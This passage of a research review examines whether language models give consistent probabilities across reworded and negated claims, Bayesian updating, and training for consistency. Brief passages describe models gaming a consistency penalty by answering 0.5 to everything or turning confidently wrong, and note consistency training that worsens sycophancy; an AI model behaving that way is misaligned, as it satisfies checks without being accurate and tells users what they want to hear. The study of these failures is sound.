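In every row, the odds in one column are about four times the odds in the other, because each set of images multiplies both odds by the same number. Changing the wording of the question therefore shifts the odds as much as one set of images does. The two credences converge only because both approach 1, which takes several independent pieces of evidence that point the same way.

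### Neighbours' opinions and mirrored claims

Some researchers use language models to simulate a group of people and study how opinions spread among them. In each round, a model receives a claim, its character's current probability for the claim, and the probabilities reported by the character's neighbours. It returns a new probability, which becomes the character's credence in the next round. Imel and Qi tested whether this update depends on how the claim is worded.

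They did so by rewriting the whole request. In one version, the claim is that a token is red, the character gives it a probability of 0.25, and four neighbours give it 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. In the other, the claim is that the token is blue, the character gives it 0.75, and the neighbours give it 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The prompt states that the token is either red or blue, so both versions contain the same information. However much weight the neighbours' opinions deserve, it should be the same in both versions, and the two answers should sum to 1.

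Because the prompt supplies the prior, the model can't start from two different priors, as in the Taiwan example. Any discrepancy has to come from how the model handles the information in the prompt.

Imel and Qi used three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They first gave Qwen 2,304 situations from a simulation of fictional events on a campus. The characters had received an official source one round earlier but now saw only probabilities. Qwen's paired answers summed to 1.18 on average. The average distance from 1 was 0.19, close to the average excess of 0.18, so nearly all of the error was upward. When Imel and Qi put the official source back into the prompt, the average sum fell to 0.89. A fixed bias toward yes would keep the sum above 1 in both cases, so it can't fully explain the results.

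Qwen's average sum also exceeded 1 on 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, at 1.19. The average was 1.35 for claims the fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for claims they had refuted. The average for refuted claims is close to 1 only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The sums for these claims differed from 1 by an average of 0.29.

Imel and Qi compared Qwen's answers on the same claims when all four neighbours agreed with the character and when all four disagreed. Disagreement raised credences by 0.38 when they had started below one half, but lowered them by only 0.23 when they had started above it. Every claim appeared in both its original and its negated wording, so a consistent model would have moved equally far in both directions, but Qwen moved further when the neighbours favoured the sentence it was shown.

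The cleanest results come from the 24 miniature worlds with two possible outcomes, where Imel and Qi also paraphrased each claim. For all three models, the discrepancy between complementary claims was two to ten times as large as the discrepancy between paraphrases. Trouble with the word "not" can't fully explain this, because neither complementary claim contained it. Replacing "blue" with "not red" made the discrepancy between complements larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma.

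In half of the tests, the prompt also included a record of what had happened, described as exact and free of errors, so the model only had to read the record and answer 1 or 0. Qwen was exactly consistent on 215 of 288 pairs and Llama on 210. Qwen's average discrepancy was 0.17 over all 288 pairs, so it must have been about two thirds over the 73 inconsistent ones. Qwen's errors were concentrated in worlds about which of two events came first, whether an item belongs to a set, and whether a number is below a threshold.

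These results come from models with three or four billion parameters that were prompted to simulate a participant. The models may have been imitating people, who often agree with whatever statement they read, though this is less plausible when the prompt contains an error-free record of the answer. Either way, the results don't show how a larger assistant would update its own forecasts.

### Averages and single answers

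Imel and Qi measure the discrepancy between a model's average answers separately from the discrepancy between its single answers. In their example, a model answers each of two complementary questions with 0.2 or 0.8, each half the time. There are four equally likely pairs of answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Sum | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
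| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The average answer to each question is 0.5, so the averages sum to 1, but the sum of a single pair of answers differs from 1 by 0.3 on average. This average discrepancy can never be smaller than the discrepancy of the averages. If the two are equal and above zero, repeating the questions and averaging the answers won't reduce the discrepancy.

Imel and Qi asked each question 80 times in six of their worlds, at a temperature of 0.2. For Llama with the record visible, the discrepancy was 0.168 between averaged answers and 0.184 between single answers. In every other combination of model and evidence, the two figures were the same. Qwen with the record visible gave the same answer all 80 times. The inconsistency was therefore almost entirely systematic, although a temperature of 0.2 allows little randomness.

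### Two populations that should mirror each other

A simulation feeds each answer into later requests, so a discrepancy can affect everything that follows. To test this, Imel and Qi put eight characters in a ring, each with four neighbours, and gave them credences from 0.20 to 0.80 in one outcome. A second ring started with the complementary credences in the other outcome. If every update were consistent, the two populations would remain mirror images in every round. An artificial agent that averaged its own credence with those of its neighbours kept them mirrored, apart from rounding.

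For every language model, the populations had separated by the fifth round, whether or not the record of the outcome was visible. When it was visible, Qwen's populations differed by about 0.23 to 0.28 on average, and this gap changed little after the first round, while the gaps for Llama and Gemma kept growing. Once two populations have separated, their characters no longer receive mirrored information, so later gaps measure how far the populations have drifted apart rather than how inconsistent each new answer is.

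The wording also affected accuracy. When the record was visible in every round, Llama's average Brier loss after five rounds was 0.071 with one wording and 0.345 with the other. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, so with the second wording, characters who could read the correct answer did worse on average than if they had expressed no opinion.

### Posteriors compared with a model's own numbers

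Other studies keep the wording fixed and test whether a model's posterior follows from its own prior and likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, took all three from the probabilities that models gave to pieces of text. They used models that developers had trained only to continue text, with up to about 14 billion parameters. For each pair of competing hypotheses, they computed two quantities:

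expected update = log [P(evidence given the first) / P(evidence given the second)]

observed update = log (posterior odds) − log (prior odds)

For an exact Bayesian, the two are always equal. Imran and colleagues calculated the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation, and called it the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Larger models generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. The largest Qwen model still updated in the expected direction only 76% of the time.

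All the models also updated too little. Llama 3.1 8B moved by an average of only 0.46 units for each unit of expected update. At that rate, the satellite images would move it from 0.35 to about 0.50, although its own likelihoods implied 0.68. Imran and colleagues don't know why this happens. It may have to do with their measure, since the shortfall was greater when the text of the evidence was improbable.

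The coefficient can't detect a prior that changes with the wording, because the observed update is measured from the prior. A model that goes from 0.35 to 0.68 for one wording and from 0.12 to 0.35 for the other makes the right update both times. Imran and colleagues used the same introductory text for every hypothesis in a category, so their results show that larger models update more as Bayes' rule requires, but don't show that their credences depend less on wording.

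Imran and colleagues also acknowledge that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures. The earlier study measured the size of the errors, which can penalise a model for more confident predictions, while a correlation does not.

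Long interactions may also make updating worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same coefficient to games where players must infer hidden information. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than their stated beliefs did. Agreement with Bayes' rule weakened as the games went on, and the updates became smaller.

### When the Bayesian answer is worse

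*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. As Filbry and colleagues describe it, the study elicited priors and likelihoods from the models for four fixed hypotheses, multiplied them, and measured how far the models' posteriors were from the result. Some of the ways gave nearly Bayesian updates. With others, the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better performance on the task.

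This can happen when a model's likelihoods are wrong. Suppose the satellite images are four times as likely if a blockade is coming as if one isn't, but a model states likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.04, a ratio of 20. With a prior of 0.35, Bayes' rule then gives 0.92. If the model instead answers 0.70, it violates Bayes' rule given its stated likelihoods but comes much closer to the correct 0.68. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in some way.

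In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. They gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and asked whether the patient would be classified as diabetic. The models answered T or F, and the probability of the T token was the prior. In the next turn, the models saw the remaining measurements and answered again, which gave the posterior. Pal and colleagues also elicited likelihoods and calculated what the posterior should have been.

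The average squared difference between the two posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of about 0.24 for Llama and 0.33 to 0.50 for the others. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior it stated directly was a worse predictor of the diagnosis than both the calculated posterior and the model's own prior, so seeing more of the patient's measurements made the predictions less accurate.

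Calculating the posterior for a model would therefore have improved these diagnoses, but would often have worsened results on Chen and colleagues' tasks. Neither method is always reliable, because the likelihoods used in the calculation may be wrong, and so may the update a model makes when it answers directly. Both studies compare a model's answers with a Bayesian calculation rather than comparing two wordings of a hypothesis.

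A fixed lean toward T can't easily explain what Pal and colleagues found. Suppose a model's lean doubles the odds of T for every question. Its prior and posterior odds are then both twice what they should be. But applying Bayes' rule to the doubled prior odds also doubles the predicted posterior odds, so the lean cancels out as long as it doesn't affect the likelihoods. Something else must differ between the first answer and the second. It might be a mistake in weighing the evidence, or a lean that grows or shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

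### Forecasts that don't guide bets

Pal and colleagues also asked models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. The models bet on the side their own forecasts favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their forecasts more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin toss. Their bets were also stable across two betting goals, with a correlation of about 85% to 90% between the directions they chose.

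Even if a rational forecaster should treat the market's probability as evidence and revise her own, moving toward the market's figure does not give her a reason to reverse her bet. Suppose she gives an event 60% and the market gives it 40%. If she moves partway, to 50% say, she still thinks the event is more likely than the market price implies, so she should still bet on it. If she adopts the market's figure, she has no reason to bet on either side. Betting against the event would make sense only if her probability fell below 40%.

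Asking a model for a forecast and asking it for a bet are different requests, so this comparison tests more than wording. But it bears on whether a model has credences. Ramsey held that an agent's credences show in the bets it would accept, and these models' forecasts often fail to predict their bets.

In a last test from the same work, a user rejected the model's answer, for example by saying it was incorrect. A model should give up an answer more readily when it is less confident in it. Pal and colleagues scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always sticks more often to answers it is more confident in. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when they measured its confidence by repeated sampling, but only 0.04 when they used token probabilities. The same behaviour therefore looked fairly rational by the first measure and almost unrelated to the model's confidence by the second.

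### Credences that move without evidence

Before any evidence comes in, a Bayesian expects her posterior to equal her prior on average. In the earlier weather example, the probability that the forecaster predicts a warmer Saturday is 0.65. If the forecaster does, the Bayesian's credence in a warmer Saturday rises from 0.70 to about 0.86, and if not, it falls to 0.40. The average is (0.65 × 0.86) + (0.35 × 0.40) = 0.70, the same as the prior. If the average were higher or lower, she would already expect her credence to move in that direction, and should change it at once.

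Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, checked whether a model's answers have it when the model answers one multiple-choice question many times in a row. Let θₙ be the probabilities that the model gives to the options after it has written n answers. The condition is

E[θₙ₊ₖ given the first n answers] = θₙ for every k.

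Kim and colleagues read the probabilities from the tokens of the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B violated the condition at the start because its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers before settling. The drift was much weaker when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given to the plain question in separate requests.

The accuracy results cast doubt on Kim and colleagues' description of the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it fails to reach immediately. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama answered 78% correctly when asked in the ordinary way but only 50% when the researchers used its long sequences of answers. With the five earlier answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%. The settled probabilities may partly reflect the model copying its own previous answers, which can also produce stable probabilities.

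The martingale condition is also too weak for a forecaster who learns nothing new. Her credence shouldn't change at all, but the condition allows changes that average out to zero. A model that becomes surer of an option because it happened to pick that option three times is treating its own guesses as evidence.

Kim and colleagues kept the questions and options the same but told Llama to write a whole sequence of answers. This change to the prompt lowered its accuracy on those common-sense questions by 28 percentage points, a larger effect than most rewordings have.

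### Wording or poor calculation

A model's posterior can be wrong because the wording changed its prior or because it miscalculated the update. Two hypothetical models show the difference. Both see the satellite images, and both should multiply the odds of a blockade by four:

| | Credence in a blockade before, from the plain and negated questions | Credence after | Compared with Bayes' rule within one wording | Compared across wordings |
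|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two priors, correct updating | 0.35 and 0.12 | 0.68 and 0.35 | no error | inconsistent |
| One prior, weak updating | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.50 and 0.50 | updates too little | consistent |

The studies by Imran, Pal and Chen would not detect the first model's fault, and a complement test would not detect the second's. Real models may have both faults, but none of these studies measured both in the same model.

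There is good evidence for each fault. In Filbry and colleagues' protein problems, reasoning fixed most of the errors and the rest were mainly numerical slips, so the main problem was poor calculation. When Imel and Qi supplied an exact record of the outcome, there was nothing to calculate. Qwen and Llama still gave inconsistent answers in about a quarter of the pairs, which poor arithmetic can't explain.

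These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show how much each fault contributes to an ordinary forecast. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask one model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior in both the plain and the negated wording, several times each. Calculation errors would show up as a gap between the model's posterior and the one Bayes' rule gives from the prior and likelihoods stated in the same wording. A gap between the calculated posteriors for the two wordings would show how much the wording matters through the prior and likelihoods. The repeated answers would show how much of either gap is noise.

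Better calculation alone would make the second hypothetical model Bayesian, but it would not help the first, which already updates correctly. However much evidence the first model sees, its odds of a blockade will be about four times as high when it is asked one question as when it is asked the other.

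## Whether models can be made consistent, and whether that makes them more accurate

A user who gets two conflicting forecasts for one event can average them, and a developer can train the model to give matching answers. Both methods remove most of the contradictions they target, but the gains in accuracy are mostly small or uncertain.

### Averaging the two answers

Suppose that a model gives a probability of q₀ to a claim in one chat and q₁ to its negation in another. The second answer implies a probability of 1 − q₁ for the claim. Imel and Qi average the two estimates:

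R = (q₀ + 1 − q₁) / 2.

For the negation, q₀ and q₁ change places, and the same formula gives

(q₁ + 1 − q₀) / 2 = 1 − R.

The two repaired answers therefore always sum to 1. For Gemini's Taiwan forecasts, R is (0.35 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.235, so the repaired answers are 0.235 and 0.765, the coherent pair used earlier to illustrate the argument from accuracy.

As that argument showed, the repair lowers the average squared error of the two answers by δ²/4 whether or not the event happens, where δ is the complement sum minus 1. For the Taiwan pair, the reduction is about 0.013. It shrinks quickly as the answers get closer to coherence, and for a complement sum of 1.1 it is only 0.0025. The 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested had an average Brier loss of about 0.2, so a reduction of 0.0025 would remove little more than 1% of the error.

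The average can also be worse than one of the original answers. Imel and Qi saw this when they used repaired answers in their simulated populations, where each answer feeds into the next round. With the record of the outcome visible, the repair gave all three models a lower final loss than the average for their two original wordings. But only Gemma ended with a lower loss than it had with its better original wording. Llama's loss after the repair was below the average of its two original losses (0.071 and 0.345) but not below the lower one. A user seldom knows in advance which wording is better, so the average loss is the fairer comparison, but a developer who had tested both wordings would do better to keep the one with the lower loss.

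Reminding the model that the two outcomes are complementary was less reliable. In the simulation, the reminder lowered Llama's loss on the worse wording from 0.345 to 0.209 but made Gemma less accurate. When Qwen gave single answers without the record, the reminder increased its inconsistency by about 0.1.

Dragonevskiy applied a similar repair to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 206 pairs of statements. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that expressed the same claim in different ways. The drop is compatible with the guarantee, because squared error can fall even when fewer answers are on the right side of one half. If a model gives a true claim 0.55 in one wording and 0.10 in another, averaging changes both to 0.325. The total squared error falls from 1.01 to 0.91, but both answers are now below one half.

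### Ten rules for forecasters

Questions can be logically related in many ways besides negation. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters against ten consistency rules and asked whether those that obey the rules also predict events better.

They score each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee herself by correcting the model's forecasts. If she moves a forecast from p₀ to p, she earns log p − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. Let a be the model's forecast for a claim and b its forecast for the negation. The trader moves them to p and 1 − p, so her profit is

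log [p² / (a(1 − b))] if the claim is true, and

log [(1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)] if it is false.

Her guaranteed profit is highest when these two amounts are equal. Solving for p and substituting gives a profit of

−2 log [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

With a = 0.35 and b = 0.88, the square roots are 0.205 and 0.756, and the profit is about 0.079. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the profit is at least 0.01, roughly what a trader could make from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The trader's corrected forecast for a blockade is 21.3%, slightly below the simple average of 23.5%, because this method averages the log-odds, which gives more weight to the more extreme estimate. The profit is also larger for errors near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are as far from summing to 1 as forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, but the profit is 0.057.

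The forecasters were eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They answered questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and questions a model wrote from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's average violation and its Brier loss, leaving out forecasters that did worse than answering 0.5 every time. A positive number means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

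| Rule | What it requires | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B are equivalent | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
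| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
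| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How well a forecaster obeys the rules on conditional probabilities is the best guide to its accuracy. The negation and paraphrase rules, the two closest to this report's subject, are unreliable guides, and on the news questions the forecasters that obeyed the negation rule better were slightly less accurate. One possible reason is that a forecaster can obey seven of the ten rules by answering 0.5 to every question. Doing so breaks only the "but" rule and the two conditional rules, which have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. However, the "but" rule has a low correlation on the questions from forecasting sites, so this can't be the whole explanation.

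With so few forecasters, each correlation is imprecise. The models are also old. o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the negation rule in more than half of cases. The newer models Potash tested almost never broke it, but their task was easier.

### Repairing one rule at a time

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects itself. For each question, it writes a related one, asks the underlying model both, and returns the trader's corrected forecast. Given Gemini's two answers, it would return 21.3% instead of 35% for a blockade of Taiwan.

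Correcting a forecast by averaging it with the forecast for a paraphrase does not guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Averaging the first two gives a corrected forecast of about 0.55 for the original question. If a user asks the first paraphrase directly, the forecaster averages 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65, so the two corrected forecasts still differ by about 0.1. Pairing a question with its negation works better because negating a claim twice leads back to the original question.

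Repeating the correction, each time on the previous output, makes the answers more consistent but requires many more calls to the model. Paleka and colleagues applied it up to four times with GPT-4o-mini. Violations of the negation rule fell most, followed by violations of the paraphrase rule, and the forecaster could improve on both at once. But correcting for one rule did not reliably reduce violations of the others, and accuracy did not reliably improve.

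The lack of a clear gain in accuracy is less surprising because averaging guarantees only a small one. Detecting an improvement of 0.0025 in Brier loss would take far more than the thousand or so questions tested. The failure to improve on other rules is more informative, because if the correction had brought out a single underlying view of the world, we would expect that view to obey those rules too.

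### Training without an answer key

Training changes the model itself, so that it gives consistent answers without anyone having to ask extra questions. Developers usually need correct answers or human ratings to train a model, but a penalty for incoherence needs neither. Andrews describes how one could compute it:

1. A program lists some basic possibilities, exactly one of which must happen. For rain in Boston and New York tomorrow, there are four: rain in both cities, only in Boston, only in New York, or in neither.
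2. It combines these into events, such as "it will rain in at least one of the two cities". Because the program built the events, it knows how they are related.
3. The model states a probability for each event.
4. The program finds the best Dutch book against these numbers, and the guaranteed profit is the penalty.

Computing the penalty doesn't require knowing whether it rained. Andrews suggests writing each event in several ways, so that the penalty also covers paraphrases, and using a second model to find problems the first is likely to get wrong. He reports no training experiment, and he stresses that the penalty can only supplement other training signals.

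Training could reduce the penalty on the Taiwan forecasts to zero by lowering the 88% to 65%, lowering the 35% to 12%, or changing both. The penalty does not favor any of these over the others.

Pres and colleagues make a broader case for training of this kind. They define a function φ that looks at a model's answers to several related questions and returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Developers could maximize

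ordinary training objective + λ × average of φ,

where λ sets how much consistency matters. They could also treat consistency as a strict constraint, or move the model toward the nearest set of answers that satisfies it. Pres and colleagues argue that this is practical because a model can often tell whether two answers conflict more easily than it can produce a consistent answer from scratch, so models could do the checking.

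They hope that training a model on some forms of consistency would make it consistent in general, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow others. The repaired forecaster is some evidence against this, but it isn't a direct test because it corrected a model's answers without changing the model.

An untested proposal, *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, would extend the idea to other operations. Under the proposal, asking for a person's father and asking for the same person's "male parent" should give the same distribution of answers, and expanding a summary should produce something like the original text. The proposal acknowledges that this wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries.

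### Consistent without being right

The main objection to all such training is that a model can satisfy the penalty without learning anything true, and the easiest way to do so depends on what developers reward.

If they reward written probabilities that sum to 1, the model can answer 0.5 to every claim and its negation. If they reward yes/no answers that match, it can become certain of everything. A coherent model that answers yes to a claim with probability p answers yes to the denial with probability 1 − p, so two independent answers conflict with probability

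p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.62 this is 47%, the rate calculated earlier for a model with no lean toward yes. The rate is zero only when p is 0 or 1, so a reward for matching yes/no answers would push a reasonably uncertain model toward overconfidence. If the model is allowed to answer "Cannot be determined", it can also avoid contradictions by always giving that answer.

The argument from accuracy doesn't rule out any of this. It shows that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones lowers their error, but training may move them somewhere else. If Gemini changed both Taiwan forecasts to 0.5 and there was no blockade, their total squared error would rise from 0.137 to 0.5.

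Consistency can also preserve an existing bias. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, as a kind of inconsistency, since a model's answer to a factual question shouldn't change when the user states an opinion. Several groups have trained models to resist the influence of such opinions. But Pres and colleagues also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can make sycophancy worse in models set up to study the problem.

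People can be consistently wrong too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers never contradicted each other, but only 60% were correct on the test questions, where guessing would give 50%.

Pres and colleagues therefore recommend training for consistency and accuracy together, or adding consistency training at the end while limiting how far the model's behavior can change.

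### What happened when a model was trained this way

Dragonevskiy tested both the penalty and the recommended remedy, though only on small models. In every version, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer yes/no questions about facts with known answers. Some versions added a penalty equal to the profit of the best two-bet Dutch book, based on the model's answers either to a claim and its negation or to one claim in a Russian and an English format. The last version also added an accuracy term, which penalized the squared error of the answers in these pairs wherever the truth was known.

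| Training | Median profit, claim and negation | Mean profit, Russian and English formats | New facts correct (%) | Chained comparisons correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3 | 73.0 |
| Facts only (ten runs) | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2 | 94.0 |
| Facts and penalty (four runs) | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9 | 70.4 |
| Facts, penalty and accuracy term (ten runs) | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8 | 91.4 |

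A profit of 0.237 on a claim and its negation means that the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.474. The penalty almost eliminated this error, even on statements that weren't in the training data. Without the accuracy term, however, two of the four runs fell to chance on chained comparisons, which ask the model to combine facts given in the prompt. As the objection predicts, some models gave everything a probability of about 0.5, and others gave confident answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

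With the accuracy term, eight of ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and another narrowly missed it. These ten runs used a weaker penalty, but four more runs with the original penalty also avoided the collapse. Dragonevskiy had also begun to keep the best version from each run, using a score that included accuracy, and this may have contributed to the improvement.

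This remedy loses some of the original appeal because the accuracy term needs correct answers. The penalty still reduced profit beyond what the correct answers achieved alone. With the accuracy term but no penalty, the average profit between the Russian and English formats was 0.137, no better than after training on facts alone. For claims and their negations, the accuracy term alone reduced the median profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the penalty removed nearly all the rest.

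Making models more consistent did not clearly make them more accurate. Models trained with the penalty and the accuracy term got 84.8% of new facts right, compared with 83.2% for models trained on facts alone. Dragonevskiy describes such differences as within the noise.

A model might also learn to handle only the phrases it sees in training. Dragonevskiy tested this on a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini, by training it with only "it is not the case that" and then testing it with the Russian for "it is false that". The median profit with the new phrase was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for a version trained without the penalty, so most of the improvement carried over. It was still far above the median with the familiar phrase, which rounded to zero. However, the mean with the familiar phrase was 0.076, so the model must still have contradicted itself badly on some pairs.

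Results with the larger Qwen2.5-7B were less stable. In one of four runs with the accuracy term, accuracy on facts dropped to 51%. Four more runs with different weights for the penalty and the accuracy term had no such failure, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to be conclusive. The study has not been peer reviewed by outsiders, and neither this experiment nor the others covers forecasts about real events such as a blockade of Taiwan.

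### Choosing answers that predict each other

Wen and colleagues have the best evidence that a model can become more accurate by making its own answers fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of statements as true or false without an answer key and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for the labels with the highest score on

α × (how well the labels predict each other) − (number of contradictions),

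where α is a weight. To measure how well labels predict each other, the method shows the model all the labeled statements except one and takes the log of the probability that the model gives to the missing label. It adds up these values for all the statements.

One example has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Logic requires only that the labels within each pair differ, which leaves four possible labelings. When a model is given "honesty is more harmless than lying" marked true, it assigns a high probability to "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating" also being true, so the labeling that marks both true scores highest.

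The method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, because trying every labeling is impossible for thousands of statements. It fixes any contradiction that results and usually keeps a change if the score goes up. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on three tasks. Most columns compare different sources of training labels. The last column shows contrast-consistent search, which looks only for logical consistency in a model's internal activity.

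| Task | Labels that predict each other (%) | Reference labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | Contrast-consistent search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

(The reference labels are the correct answers in the first two rows and one person's judgment of each pair in the third.)

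This success comes less from logical consistency than from how well the labels predict each other, which depends on what the model already knows. When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction count, accuracy on the questions about misconceptions fell only moderately. On the task of comparing replies, however, the method then almost always gave every statement the same label, a failure that the logical rules prevent.

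The method therefore fails when the model has no suitable concept to draw on. Wen and colleagues tested it on choosing the better of two poems, where the correct answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing would lead a model to judge poems this way, and the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this limit theoretically. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a model gives to its set of answers, and proves that training for coherence can improve accuracy when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well.

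Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The method did about as well on average as training on human ratings, with better scores on chat and safety but worse scores on math and code. One of Anthropic's own reward models assigned the scores, not users. None of these tests measured whether the trained models became more consistent when someone reworded a question, so they don't show that fixing such contradictions improves accuracy.

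### Whether consistency causes accuracy

More consistent models tend to be more accurate, both in the tests by Paleka and colleagues and among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar compared. Consistency might make models more accurate, or accuracy might make them more consistent, since perfectly accurate probabilities are coherent. More capable models might also be better at both, and Paleka and colleagues think this explains part of their result.

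If general ability fully explained the link between consistency and forecasting accuracy, a general test should predict accuracy about as well as consistency does. Paleka and colleagues checked this with MMLU, a broad exam for language models. The correlation between a model's error rate on the exam and its Brier loss was 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. For all ten consistency rules together, the correlations with Brier loss were 0.62 and 0.49. Consistency predicted accuracy slightly better, but the differences are too small to mean much with so few forecasters.

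Experiments that change either consistency or accuracy are better evidence of whether one affects the other. When Paleka and colleagues made a forecaster more consistent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Dragonevskiy's penalty also greatly improved consistency without clearly improving accuracy. Averaging the two forecasts for a claim does lower their error on average, but usually by very little.

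There is some evidence that training a model to be more accurate can also make it more consistent. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of real forecasting questions and found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests, even though the training didn't reward consistency. But when Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts alone, its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, while its answers about chains of comparisons became less consistent. The average profit from those inconsistencies rose from 0.004 to 0.020, which is still small.

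The correlation can still help someone choose between models for forecasting events that are years away. It may stop being useful once developers train models on the same consistency rules, because a model can then improve its consistency score without forecasting better. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose the tests that a model is most likely to fail. They have also published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to check whether the models that answered more consistently were also more accurate.
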